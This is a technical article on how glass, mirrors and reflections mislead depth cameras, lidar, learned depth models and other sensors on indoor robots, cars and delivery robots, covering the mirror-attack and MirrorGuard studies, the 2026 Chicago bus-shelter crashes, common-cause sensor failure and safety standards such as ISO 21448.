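This leaves out the smaller rewards and the option of creeping forward, but it suggests that a developer who adds glass panes would also have to penalize collisions much more or waiting much less. In a building where one doorway in 20 has a closed glass door, a policy with these rewards would do best by ignoring every glass door.

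Simulated glass would be more useful if it had realistic traces, such as frames, handles, smudges and reflections. The policy could then learn to slow down only where glass is likely. These traces are hard to find in the small depth images that such policies use. Wang and colleagues' simulated camera has 48 columns for an 87° view, so at 1 m each pixel covers a width of about 4 cm, more than that of most door handles. A higher-resolution colour camera would show far more of these traces, but the simulator would then have to render realistic images of glass, which is much slower than casting one ray per pixel.

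### Policies that get their depth from a learned model

A robot without a depth camera can run a learned depth model on ordinary photographs and pass the result to its policy. If the model tends to give the depth of a glass pane, the policy receives a solid surface at the right distance, as it did in simulation, and can stop. If it tends to give the depth of the background instead, the pane is missing from the policy's input, as it is with a depth camera.

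Correcting the depth can help. Zheng and colleagues reconstructed a room with a glass balcony door, where the raw sensor depth had large holes. Their correction, based on a learned model, restored the flat surface of the glass. But their system passes the corrected depth to a mapping program and a planner, so their work doesn't show how a policy trained on depth images would react.

A learned model also creates new problems. It outputs a depth for every pixel, so a policy that had learned to treat missing data as a warning would lose that signal. The model may also switch between the glass and the background from one image to the next, which would make an obstacle appear and disappear in the policy's input. And if the model overestimates all distances by 50%, a pane at 1.4 m appears at 2.1 m. Many of these policies limit depth to 2 m, so they would receive the same value for the pane as for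 empty space.

Developers may also change how the robot behaves at glass by changing the depth model and leaving the policy as it is. Depth Anything V1 tends to give the distance to the background behind the glass, while the general version of V2 more often gives the distance to the glass itself. Switching from V1 to this version could make a robot that walks into glass doors usually stop, and a later update could reverse the change. A test of the policy with one depth model is therefore weak evidence of its safety with another.

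## Mirrors, glass and phantom obstacles on the road

Glass rarely stands across a traffic lane, so cars seldom have the corridor problem that indoor robots do. Most of the glass and polished metal around a car is beside the road or on other vehicles, and rain can make the road reflective too. Glass walls matter mainly in car parks and at shop fronts, where cars drive slowly.

Elsewhere, speed makes depth errors more serious. If a car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) takes half a second to react and slows down by 6 m/s every second, its stopping distance is

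$$13.9 \times 0.5 + \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 23 \text{ m}$$

At 100 km/h it is about 78 m, so the car has to interpret a doubtful reading correctly from far away.

A phantom obstacle is also more dangerous on the road. An indoor robot that stops for one loses a few seconds, but a car that brakes hard may be hit from behind. In the earlier mapping example, a collision was 50 times as bad as a detour, so the robot did best by avoiding any cell with more than a 2% chance of being occupied. If a needless emergency stop is a fifth as bad as a collision, the threshold rises to 17%. A car therefore can't compensate for poor sensing by braking whenever it is in doubt.

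### Trucks, wet roads and shop windows

Suppose a car follows 20 m behind a truck with a flat, mirror-polished rear door, and both drive at 20 m/s. If the car's stereo camera matches the reflection instead of the door, it measures the front of its own car 40 m ahead, also moving at 20 m/s. A cruise control set to a two-second gap would not slow the car, although the real gap is one second.

Emergency braking based on time to collision would work better. If the truck slows to 15 m/s, the door gets 5 m closer every second and the reflection 10 m closer. The time to collision is 20/5 = 4 s for the door and 40/10 = 4 s for the reflection, so the system would brake at the right moment. Real doors also have hinges, lights and number plates, where the camera can measure depth correctly. On a curved tank, neighbouring lidar beams bounce off in different directions, which makes phantoms fainter, distorts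 them and shifts them as the car moves.

Standing water acts as a horizontal mirror. A lidar beam from a sensor 2 m above the road meets the water 20 m ahead at such a shallow angle that about half of the light reflects forwards. If that light hits another vehicle and returns by the same path, a phantom vehicle appears below the road. Software can use the road's height to discard this phantom, but one behind an upright window is harder to discard.

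*Ghost-FWL* (Ikeda, Hara and colleagues, 2026) studied phantoms at glass façades, building entrances and indoor glass walls. Most lidars keep only the one to three strongest echoes of each pulse. The researchers instead used a lidar's raw signal, which records the returning light in up to 700 time steps, each about a nanosecond long, or 15 cm of distance. They collected 24,412 labelled frames in ten places and trained a network to classify each echo as an object, glass, a phantom or noise.

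They then ran a standard object detector on 102 frames with glass nearby. When the lidar kept the three strongest echoes, the detector labeled 67.9% of the phantoms as pedestrians. After the network removed the echoes it classified as phantoms, that fell to 1.34%. This score counts only phantoms, so a filter that also deleted real pedestrians would score just as well.

The researchers labelled an echo from the zone behind the glass as a phantom if it lay more than 0.5 m from anything on a 3D map of the place. By this rule, a real person who walked behind the glass after the mapping would also count as a phantom, though experts reviewed the labels and may have caught such cases.

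Phantoms can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. On a 23.4 m test route in and around an office building, the average position error was 0.72 m with two echoes per pulse, 1.55 m with three and 0.25 m after filtering. Ikeda and colleagues cite an error of 0.29 m as enough for a vehicle to drift into a lane boundary on an ordinary road. The third echo increased the error, so recording more distances per direction helps only if the software can identify the real ones.

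Car makers warn drivers about glass walls. The manual for Subaru's EyeSight driver assistance, in a copy on Manuals.online, lists walls and doors made of glass or mirrors among the obstacles the system may not detect. Suzuki lists mirror walls, mirror doors and glass walls in the manual for its 2016 Ignis.

### A person behind a parked car

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old child outside a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the taxi was passing a queue of stopped cars at 17 mph (27 km/h). The child got out of one of the cars and hurried across the road, passing in front of that car and behind a large Chevrolet Suburban. Waymo said the taxi braked to 6 mph before contact, TechSpot reports. The child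 had minor injuries.

The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and its preliminary report doesn't mention windows. A nine-year-old may be too short to be seen through the windows of a tall SUV. But an adult behind a lower car is often visible through the glass, and a depth map that records only the nearest surface leaves that person out.

Suppose a car drives at 30 km/h towards a parked car, and one pixel of its camera shows an adult on the far side through two of the parked car's windows. The near window is 10 m away, the far window 11.5 m and the person 12.5 m. Each window has two faces, so the person is the fifth layer. A depth map that records only the first surface stores 10 m for that pixel.

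A pedestrian detector may still find the person in the photograph. But if the software takes the distance from the depth map, it places the person 10 m away, in the parked car. The planner may then treat the person as a passenger rather than a pedestrian who is about to cross.

If the person steps out when the moving car is 8 m away, the car travels 4.2 m during its half-second reaction. It then brakes over the remaining 3.8 m and hits the person at about 17 km/h. If it had detected the person earlier and already slowed to 20 km/h, it would stop after 5.3 m.

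An occupancy map can mark the space behind the parked car as unknown, and a cautious planner could slow down in case someone is there. But then it would have to slow down beside almost every parked car. If the car can detect the person, it can slow down only where it needs to.

Tinted glass limits how much this helps. If each of the two windows lets through 70% of visible light, the camera receives 49% of the light from the person. A lidar pulse crosses the windows four times on its way out and back, which leaves 24% if the glass lets through the same share of infrared. With dark glass that lets through 20%, the camera receives 4% and the lidar 0.16%.

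Layered depth models could in principle store both the window and the person, but on the fifth layer SeeGroup was only slightly better than chance at judging which of two points was closer.

### How cars store distance

The common formats differ in how many surfaces they can hold in one direction.

| Format | What it stores in one direction | Can it hold several surfaces? |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar with one return | One distance | No |
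| Lidar with two or three returns | The strongest echoes | Yes, if later software keeps them |
| Full-waveform lidar | The returning light over time | Yes |
| Radar | A list of echoes with distance and speed | Yes, but with coarse directions |
| Stereo or learned camera depth | Usually one distance per pixel | No |
| 3D occupancy | A row of cells, each occupied, free or unknown | Yes |

Subaru's *EyeSight® Driver Assist Technology* describes two forward-facing colour cameras, with a third on some models. Stereo matching between two such cameras normally gives one distance per pixel, so it records only one surface along each line of sight.

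Radar avoids that limit, but smooth metal acts much like a mirror for the waves car radar commonly uses, which are about 4 mm long. Kia's *Limitations of Forward Collision-Avoidance Assist* lists tunnels, iron bridges, and strongly reflecting objects such as guardrails and nearby vehicles among the conditions that can impair the system.

A 3D occupancy grid can represent both a parked car and a person behind it, but a network trained on lidar points can learn the lidar's errors at glass.

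### A mirror that makes a car brake

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone could exploit these errors. They used a Kia Soul with a lidar on the roof, driven by the open-source system Autoware. A flat roadside mirror reflected the laser beams back onto the car, and the lidar placed a copy of the car behind the mirror, as the virtual-image formula predicts.

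With a small mirror, Autoware's detector detected an unknown object, which the software still treated as an obstacle. With larger mirrors, it detected a car with 65% and then 74% confidence. The researchers then let Autoware drive at 8 km/h with a safety driver on board. The vehicle stopped whenever the attack succeeded, sometimes abruptly in the middle of a turn. They don't report how often the attack failed.

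A mirror can also hide a real object. The researchers parked the car 4 m from a traffic cone and blocked the lidar's view of the cone with a mirror. The cone disappeared from the lidar data at every mirror angle they tried, and Autoware marked the cone's position as free. The mirror had reflected the beams to the ground, so the lidar returned plausible road points, and a check for missing data would not have caught the error.

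This is the more dangerous error, because the map shows open road where an obstacle stands. The car was stationary, so the test doesn't show how it would have driven. Autoware relied on lidar to detect obstacles in these tests, and a vehicle that compares lidar with other sensors might react differently.

The researchers used the driving simulator CARLA to study the consequences at higher speed. When their program added a cluster of false points to a simulated car's scan, the car braked from over 25 km/h to a stop in about a second, and the car behind ran into it. The simulation shows how a car reacts to a phantom obstacle, but it did not model a mirror's effect on each laser beam.

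### MirrorGuard

Bouferroum and colleagues designed MirrorGuard to remove such phantoms before any other software uses the lidar points. Three of the researchers also worked on the original attack. The program needs no training and works with ordinary lidar data that has one distance per pulse:

1. It searches each scan for large, flat, upright surfaces that could be mirrors.
2. It collects the points that appear to lie behind such a surface and within its outline.
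3. It checks, beam by beam, that at least half of these points lie beyond the surface. It assumes that the surface is opaque, so light from such points can only have reached the lidar by reflection.
4. It checks whether the points are unusually dark, because the light has reflected off the mirror twice.
5. It follows the suspicious points over several scans and deletes them once the evidence is strong enough.

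In tests on nine recordings from the original experiments, MirrorGuard removed 96.31% of the phantom car's points, and 98.30% of the points it removed were phantom points. It wrongly deleted 483 of 22.9 million other points. A standard detector still found 3,275 of the 3,296 real objects it had found without the filter.

The table shows the effect on driving decisions. The first two rows come from the real recordings and the last two from CARLA, where Autoware drove the car.

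| Result | Without MirrorGuard | With MirrorGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Scans in which the detector called the phantom a car | 13 of 216 | 0 of 216 |
| Scans with a phantom obstacle in the car's path, largest mirror | 41 of 85 | 1 of 85 |
| Simulated drives in which the car stopped | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Simulated drives in which the following car hit it | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The detector rarely classified the phantom as a car, but the phantom often blocked the path. Autoware stops for any obstacle on its route, whether or not the object has been classified, so a better classifier alone would not solve the problem. In the simulation, the undefended car typically stopped for less than a second, but the car behind, whose driver took 1.75 s to react, hit it every time.

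Bouferroum and colleagues also trained five published machine-learning detectors to find the phantom points. The best two nearly matched MirrorGuard when the training data included the test mirror's angle. When the angle lay outside the training range, they found only 50.0% and 60.9% of the points. A physical filter has an advantage here because the laws of reflection are the same at every angle.

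MirrorGuard deletes false points, but it can't restore a hidden object, such as a cone that the lidar never measured. The researchers also excluded curved and moving mirrors, and they didn't test bad weather or light that bounces off two mirrors.

MirrorGuard lists glass façades and wet roads as open problems. The third step of its method assumes an opaque surface, but a shop window lets the lidar measure real people behind it as well as reflected ones. On two public recordings of city driving, the method removed nothing from the car's path, even beside a row of shops. But the recordings total only 459 scans, less than a minute of driving at ten scans a second.

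The filter also delays some real information, because it holds back points near a suspected mirror, on average 4.9% of a scan, until it has checked them. In the simulation, these points reached the driving software 0.73 s after the scan, compared with 0.13 s for the others. At 30 km/h, the car travels 6.1 m in 0.73 s, so a pedestrian beside a suspected mirror could appear on the map late. At 35 km/h, the phantom was sometimes visible in only three scans, too few for the filter to confirm it.

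### Does learned camera depth help?

Learned camera depth models could do better than lidar at mirrors, because they can recognise a mirror from its frame or surroundings and give the distance to the glass. But the models that Karim and colleagues tested often put the surface behind the mirror too.

Errors from learned depth models are also harder to filter. MirrorGuard works because lidar phantoms follow a simple geometric rule. A learned model can place a reflection at the mirror, at the reflected distance or somewhere in between, and no such rule predicts which.

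For glass, the best surface to report depends on the situation. The outdoor version of Depth Anything V2 tends to report the background. This suits the parked car, because the map would give the person's distance of 12.5 m and still show the car's doors, roof and pillars. At a glass barrier in a car park, the same tendency would leave only the barrier's frame or posts on the map. A model that always reports the first surface would show the barrier but miss the person behind the car's glass.

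No single-output model therefore handles both cases. The mirror studies by Yahia and colleagues and by Bouferroum and colleagues tested only lidar perception, so they don't show whether a camera-based car would have braked for the same phantom obstacle.

### Recalls, investigations and crash reports

A search in December 2026 of recalls, regulators' investigations and crash reports found no case that named glass or a mirror as the cause. Cars do brake for obstacles that aren't there, but the records found describe other causes or none:

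- NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, is investigating false emergency braking in Daimler trucks from the model years 2017 to 2022. It counts 347 incidents, including 24 crashes, and one death.
- Hyundai recalled more than 421,000 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* (2026). Consumer Reports (2026) attributes the problem to software in the front cameras and gives 376 reports, among them four rear-end crashes.
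- Subaru's *EyeSight Warranty Extension* (2025) covers certain parts when a customer reports "phantom braking" and a workshop can reproduce it.

Some of these false alarms may have started with a reflection, but the records don't provide evidence for it.

Reports on automated vehicles are more detailed. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, and *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) sorts 1,493 of them by what the vehicle was doing and the type of collision. These categories don't show what the sensors measured, so a crash into an undetected glass barrier could look like any other crash into a fixed object.

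The written descriptions cover even small collisions. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of one of them, describes a Waymo car in Los Angeles whose roof sensor touched a car park's clearance bar at 2 mph in February 2026. A similar bump against a glass wall would probably appear in these reports too, so the absence of one is weak evidence that such collisions are rare among automated taxis.

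The crash record is much weaker evidence about phantom obstacles, because a car that brakes for a reflection and then drives on may never appear in it.

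## Adding other sensors, and why they can fail together

Delivery robots on the pavement approach glass head-on, which cars rarely do. In March 2026, two of these robots, from different companies, drove through the glass of bus shelters in Chicago two days apart. Both had more than one kind of sensor, and remote staff could take control of either.

### Two crashes in Chicago

On Sunday 22 March, a Serve Robotics robot was driving past a bus shelter near Racine and Grand Avenues, in Chicago's West Town neighbourhood. Popular Science describes video in which the robot is almost halfway past when it suddenly turns towards the shelter and smashes through a pane. Serve reported no injuries and agreed to pay for the repair, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Video shows delivery robot crash into CTA bus shelter in West Town* (2026).

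Ali Kashani, Serve's chief executive, said that three internal sensors had failed at the same time. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), a repost of a news article, quotes him describing a "Swiss cheese" design, in which the other sensors usually catch what one misses. He added that the glass was hard to see in the robot's own video.

On Tuesday 24 March, a Coco Robotics robot broke a glass pane in a shelter at Larrabee Street and North Avenue. Carl Hansen, a Coco vice president, said that cloudy weather had muted the light, making the glass hard for the robot's sensors to detect, and that a remote operator had decided to steer around one of the shelter's posts and through the shelter. He also said the crash "was not a sensor malfunction", which is consistent with his explanation because a working camera can still fail to show a clean pane.

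Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters. It also said it had improved how the system interprets glass and was updating its next generation of hardware (Chicago Sun-Times, *Delivery robot apologizes in new bus shelter ad after shattering glass*, 2026). Coco told its operators never to drive through a bus shelter, however clear the way looks, and gave them more training.

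Accounts differ on when the crashes happened. GRASP Lab's article puts the Serve crash at about 4 p.m. and the Coco crash at about 8:30 a.m. But in Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, the owner of the security camera that filmed the Serve crash says it happened on Sunday morning, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1568* (2026) puts the Coco crash at about 4 p.m. GRASP Lab's article may have swapped the two times. Popular Science dates the Serve crash to Monday rather than Sunday. The hour matters for reconstructing the light on the glass, which Hansen blamed and Vijay Kumar, a roboticist at the University of Pennsylvania, also suspects.

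### What the crashes establish

Neither company has published sensor recordings or explained how its software stores distance, so we don't know whether a depth map's one-number format, the sensors or a trained model caused the crashes. The crashes do show that robots with several sensors can drive into ordinary street glass in commercial service. According to Serve's statement, sensors meant to back each other up missed the same pane at the same moment.

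They are little evidence of how often this happens. Coco called its crash the first of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries. In Chicago, the two companies together logged nearly 30,000 miles in 2025, according to Government Technology. But the amount of glass varies from mile to mile, and nobody has published how often the robots approached glass and stopped.

It is unclear which three sensors Kashani meant. Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K*, the company's annual report for 2025, lists lidar, ultrasonic sensors and cameras among its robots' equipment. If those were the three that missed the pane, the ultrasonic miss is the surprising one, because glass reflects sound very well. The pane may have been beside the robot, outside the ultrasonic sensor's beam, until the sudden turn, or the software may have discarded a correct echo. If Kashani meant three light-based sensors, the crash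 is much easier to explain.

A remote operator is a limited backup because they watch the street through the robot's cameras, and light that hides the glass from the software may hide it from them too. Serve's annual report describes automatic braking that overrides a remote supervisor's mistake, but the braking works only if a sensor detects the obstacle. Kashani (2026) says in *Building Robots in Public* that the robots stop when uncertainty arises, but a distance measured through a clean pane looks valid, so it would not trigger a stop.

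### One cause, three misses

Engineers call the failure of several safeguards for one shared reason a common-cause failure. Suppose a robot has three sensors, and each misses a pane on 1% of approaches. If the misses are independent, all three miss together with a probability of

$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000001$$

or once in a million approaches. Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's misses come from a cause that blinds all three. If *q* is the miss rate of one sensor and *β* the shared fraction, then

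$$P = \beta q + \big((1-\beta)\,q\big)^3 = 0.001 + 0.009^3 \approx 0.001$$

That is once in a thousand approaches, so a fleet that approaches glass 1,000 times a day would have a triple miss every day on average, instead of one every three years. The first term doesn't depend on the number of sensors, so adding more soon stops helping.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two sensors | Three sensors | Four sensors |
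|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 930 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

When the sensors share 10% of their failures, the third sensor is nearly useless. Reducing the shared fraction to 1% would help far more than adding a fourth sensor.

The shared cause can lie outside the robot. Kumar points out that shelters collect dirt and snow in winter, which makes the glass easier to detect, and that a rainstorm can then wash it clear. Suppose the glass is dirty on 90% of approaches, when each of the three sensors misses it 0.1% of the time, and clean on the other 10%, when each misses it 9.1% of the time. Each sensor's average miss rate is still 1%. Even if the sensors err independently on any given day, all three miss the glass on about 0.1 × 0.091³ of approaches,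 or one in 13,000. This is 75 times the rate a developer would get by multiplying the three averages.

A developer has to find out whether the sensors miss the same panes of glass. Sensors that use light often do, because they can all measure the distance to the wall behind a clean pane.

### Ultrasound

An ultrasonic sensor sends out a click too high to hear and times the echo. Sound covers about 343 m in a second, so a pane 2 m away answers after 12 thousandths of a second. The sound has to shake the pane in order to pass through it, and even a light sheet is hard to shake tens of thousands of times a second. For sound that arrives head-on at a thin sheet, the reflected share is

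$$R = \frac{x^2}{1+x^2}, \qquad x = \frac{\pi f m}{Z}$$

where *f* is the frequency, *m* the sheet's mass per square metre, and *Z* ≈ 410 a constant for air (its density times the speed of sound). At 53 kHz, a pane 3 mm thick, with a mass of 7.5 kg per square metre, reflects practically everything. Plastic film 0.02 mm thick, at about 20 g per square metre, gives *x* ≈ 8 and still reflects about 98%.

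In October 2025, Hopkins and colleagues presented a drone that uses an ultrasonic sensor with a range of 5 m to filter out camera readings from beyond the glass. On a head-on approach with objects behind the pane, the filter raised the share of bright spots on the glass that the detector found from 65.7% to 79.6%. At a 5° tilt, it made no difference. In flight through a mock glass room, the detector found 72.3% of the spots with the filter and 45.9% without it.

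Results in ordinary buildings were weaker. The detector found 78.9% of the spots in a room with glass on half its sides, 62% along a glass hallway, and 50.4% on a floor built around a glass-walled centre. Stickers on some panes suppressed the spot. On the glass-walled floor, objects stood 10 cm or less behind seven panes, too close for the ultrasonic filter to remove them.

The system adds a pane to the depth image only when the camera sees the bright spot. Without the spot, it leaves out the pane even if the ultrasonic sensor has measured one at 2 m. A separate rule that stops the drone for any close echo would use the sensor better. In GRASP Lab's article, Malakhi Hopkins similarly says that even a sparse ultrasonic reading is enough to know that something is in front of the robot.

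In *MilliWatt Ultrasound for Navigation in Visually Degraded Environments on Palm-Sized Aerial Robots*, Velmurugan, Brush and colleagues (2026) present Saranga, a system that avoids obstacles using ultrasound instead of cameras or lidar. To test it on transparent obstacles, they stretched plastic film less than 0.02 mm thick into walls 1 to 1.6 m long and moved the walls between flights. The drone had to detect the walls to cross the room, and it succeeded in 17 of 22 flights (77%).

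The drone's propellers make so much ultrasonic noise that the echo from a 6 cm pole 1 m away is weaker than the noise. The researchers put a foam shield between the propellers and the sensors and trained a neural network to find the echo in the last 0.8 seconds of recordings. The sensors have a range of 1.66 m and use 1.2 milliwatts. The system succeeded in 18 of 20 flights in thick fog and in all 20 flights in near darkness. But in a sparse course of solid obstacles, its success rate fell from 100% at 1 m/s to 82% at 1.5 m/s and 73% at 2 m/s.

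A wheeled robot has no propellers, so noise matters less, but range still matters. Serve Robotics says its robots brake at roughly 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²). With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, a robot at 5 mph (2.2 m/s) needs about 1 m to stop, so a range of 1.66 m would be enough. Serve's third-generation robots can reach 11 mph, according to the annual report, and would need about 3.4 m to stop from that speed.

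### Radar, and the angle problem it shares

Velmurugan and colleagues placed several obstacles 1 m from five sensor set-ups and compared the readings. The table gives the results for the two transparent obstacles.

| Sensor | Glass, 3 mm | Plastic film, 0.02 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | Detected | Detected |
| Car radar, 76–81 GHz | Detected | Missed |
| Lidar | Missed | Missed |
| RealSense D435, projector on | Missed | Detected, less accurately |
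| RealSense D435, projector off | Missed | Detected, more accurately than with the projector on |

The radar's waves are nearly 4 mm long, about 200 times the thickness of the film, so the reflections from the film's two faces almost cancel out. This makes the film walls a hard test for radar, but they don't represent real buildings well, and the radar did detect the real pane. The camera probably detected the film by its wrinkles. It did better with its projector off, which the researchers think is because the projected dots landed on objects behind the film.

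The ultrasound had an "accuracy" of 89.3% across all conditions, but Velmurugan and colleagues define accuracy as one minus the average error in metres and count a missing reading as an error of 1 m. A sensor that was off by 11 cm on every reading would therefore score about the same as one that missed about one reading in nine and got the rest exactly right, though the two would behave very differently in front of a door.

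Ultrasound and radar, like lidar, can also miss glass that they meet at an angle. A pane is smooth compared with a sound wave 6 mm long or a radar wave 4 mm long, so it reflects both like a mirror and returns a strong echo only from the point where the beam meets it at a right angle. Velmurugan and colleagues saw flat boxes deflect ultrasound away from their drone. If a robot approaches a glass wall at 60° from the perpendicular, the point that returns the echo lies 60° to one side of its path. A sensor that covers only 30° on either side will probably miss it.

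Saranga's sensors cover 140°, which is wide enough to pick up the echo in this example. But a wide beam also picks up both posts of an open doorway. If a robot stops for any echo closer than 1 m, it can't pass through a door 90 cm wide, so a developer has a strong incentive to narrow the beam or ignore some echoes.

### Polarisation and heat

Polarisation cameras work best at the angles where lidar fails. Light that bounces off glass at an angle vibrates mostly in one direction, and a polarising filter can separate it from other light. The effect is complete at the angle *θ* for which

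$$\tan\theta = \frac{n_{\text{glass}}}{n_{\text{air}}} = 1.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta \approx 56^\circ$$

and disappears when the camera faces the pane squarely. Yamaguchi and three co-authors combined the two in 2020. In the description by Hopkins and colleagues, the lidar detects glass near the perpendicular and the polarisation camera detects it at large angles. The pair is a better example of complementary sensors than three devices that all need the pane to face them. However, the camera needs light to reflect off the pane, and a bright scene behind the glass can drown it. Amasiatu and Ameen, two roboticists at the University of Salford, also note that it requires specialised hardware.

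A thermal camera records heat radiation with wavelengths of roughly 8 to 14 thousandths of a millimetre, which ordinary window glass blocks. It therefore shows the pane's own temperature, mixed with some reflected heat, instead of the room behind it, which can look like open space in a colour image. A door between a heated lobby and a cold street may stand out clearly, but a bus shelter at air temperature probably won't. It was cloudy and about 2 °C during both Chicago crashes, so the glass and the street around it may have been at nearly the same temperature. A thermal camera also doesn't measure distance by itself, and it can't show a person standing behind the pane.

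### When an extra sensor makes detection worse

Developers often feed all their sensors into one neural network and let training decide how to use them. Amasiatu and Ameen tested this on a real robot in *RGB versus Early-Fusion RGB-D Glass Segmentation* (2026). They trained two copies of a small network to mark glass in images. One received only colour photographs, and the other received the same photographs plus raw depth as a fourth channel. Everything else was the same.

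On 609 test images, the colour network found 83.8% of the glass pixels, compared with 80.8% for the network with depth. The network with depth was right slightly more often when it marked a pixel as glass (83.7% against 82.4%). It had also scored better on the images the researchers used to choose their settings, so a developer who tested only on those images would have chosen it.

They then put both networks on a Pioneer P3-DX, a small wheeled research robot, with a first-generation Kinect depth camera. The robot stopped when the share of glass pixels in the middle third of the image reached a threshold. It made 20 runs, ten towards glass and ten towards other obstacles.

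| Share of glass pixels needed for a stop | Colour only: stopped for glass | Colour and depth: stopped for glass |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 35% | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 40% | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| 60% | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| All runs | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

A separate rule, which stops the robot whenever something is too close, halted it in the other two runs, and the robot touched nothing. Neither network reported glass in the ten runs without glass.

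Five runs per group are too few to show that depth does harm. If two failures fell at random among the ten glass runs, both would land in the depth group 22% of the time. The researchers also trained each network with only one random seed. Still, the result is plausible, because a network that mixes colour with unreliable depth in its first layer has little chance to learn when to give the depth less weight. Amasiatu and Ameen suggest giving the network a separate map of which depth readings are valid, or processing depth and colour separately before combining them.

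The distance stop worked as a second safeguard should, because it didn't depend on the network's judgement. The researchers don't name the sensor it used. Pioneer robots usually carry a ring of ultrasonic sensors, which would explain why it worked at glass. If the stop used the Kinect's depth instead, it shared a sensor with the network it was supposed to back up, and two successes are weak evidence that it would work at another clean pane.

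### Who gets to stop the robot

A developer using separate sensors still has to choose how many must report an obstacle before the robot stops. Suppose each of three independent sensors misses 1% of glass panes and wrongly reports an obstacle on 1% of clear paths.

| The robot stops when | Panes missed | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor detects something | 0.0001% | 3% |
| At least two detect something | 0.03% | 0.03% |
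| All three detect something | 3% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two out of three sensors to detect an obstacle before the robot stops is a sensible compromise for most obstacles. At glass it can be the worst choice for a robot with a good ultrasonic sensor, since the lidar and the camera may both measure the wall behind the pane and outvote the only correct reading. Any one sensor should be able to stop the robot there, although this leads to more needless stops. On a pavement, each of these delays the robot by a few seconds.

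Serve's rule about shelters avoids part of the problem, because a robot with a map of the shelters can slow down without detecting the glass. An outdated map or a position error would make the rule fail, but dirt, light and viewing angle wouldn't, so the rule and the sensors probably share few causes of failure. The rule covers only the shelters on the map, so it wouldn't help the hospital robots made by Diligent Robotics, which Serve bought in January 2026.

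Slowing down also makes touch usable as a last sensor. Touch doesn't depend on light, sound or viewing angle, and the drone that tapped suspected glass before choosing a route relied on it. Kashani says a Serve robot weighs about 200 lb, or 91 kg. At 0.3 m/s it carries 4 joules, and braking at 0.5 g stops it within 1 cm, so a soft bumper a few centimetres thick could absorb the contact even with a delay before the brakes engage. At 5 mph the robot carries about 230 joules and needs half a metre to brake, far more than a bumper can provide.

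## What safety testing and standards ask for

A slow robot with a soft bumper can touch a glass door without damage, but before it goes into service, its developer has to show that it will be slow enough in the places where it works. Engineers do this in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

A safety argument for a robot that works near glass needs three numbers: how often the robot approaches a pane, how often it fails to stop, and how much harm a collision does at the robot's speed. A robot that approaches glass 50 times a day and misses it once in 1,000 approaches will hit a pane about every 20 days. That may be tolerable at 0.3 m/s but unacceptable at 2 m/s. The argument holds only for the places, speeds and weather that the developer intended, which standards call the operational design domain.

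### A hazard with nothing broken

A lidar that measures the wall behind a clean pane of glass has none of the faults safety engineers traditionally look for, such as a broken cable or a software crash. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, covers this kind of hazard in road vehicles.

The central term is the triggering condition. ISO (2022) defines it as a specific condition of a scenario that starts a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. At the corridor's glass door, the same chain has four links:

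1. The triggering condition is a clean pane at an angle, with a wall close behind it.
2. The weakness is that the lidar detects glass only near the perpendicular.
3. The wrong output is a distance of 6 m instead of 2 m.
4. The hazardous behaviour is that the robot drives on at full speed.

ISO calls the weakness in the second link a performance insufficiency and separates it from an insufficiency of specification, which is a gap in the requirements. A depth map with one number per pixel is such a gap if the task needs the distances to both the glass and the person behind it. A requirement to detect every obstacle taller than 10 cm also has a gap if it doesn't specify whether transparent obstacles count, and a better sensor would not fix either problem.

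ISO also distinguishes a weakness that causes a hazard alone from one that causes a hazard only in combination with weaknesses in other parts. One triggering condition can activate several weaknesses at once, and a common-cause failure like the one Serve described in Chicago would be an example.

Developers have to identify triggering conditions, judge whether the vehicle's response is acceptable, change the design if it isn't, and keep monitoring the vehicle in use. They also have to look for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of yet. Glass and mirrors are already known hazards, and *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel, 2023) cites earlier work on mirror reflections in laser scans.

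But a known problem can still be missing from a developer's list. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2021) notes that ISO's list of scenario factors is not exhaustive. Japan's carmakers use a more systematic method in JAMA's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0*. They start from a physical model of how a sensor goes wrong, for example when radar waves also bounce off the road surface, and derive test scenarios from it. Applied to lidar and glass, the same method would produce scenarios that vary the angle of the pane and the distance of the wall behind it.

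### Which rules apply to which robot

| Document | Subject | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without faults in road vehicles | 2022, revision begun |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for vehicles that drive themselves | Third edition, 2023 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | 2023, revision begun |
| IEC 61496-3 | Laser scanners and similar protective sensors | 2018 edition, which ISO 3691-4 cites |
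| ISO 13482 | Service robots | 2014, replacement in final draft by mid-2026 |
| Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Machinery sold in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

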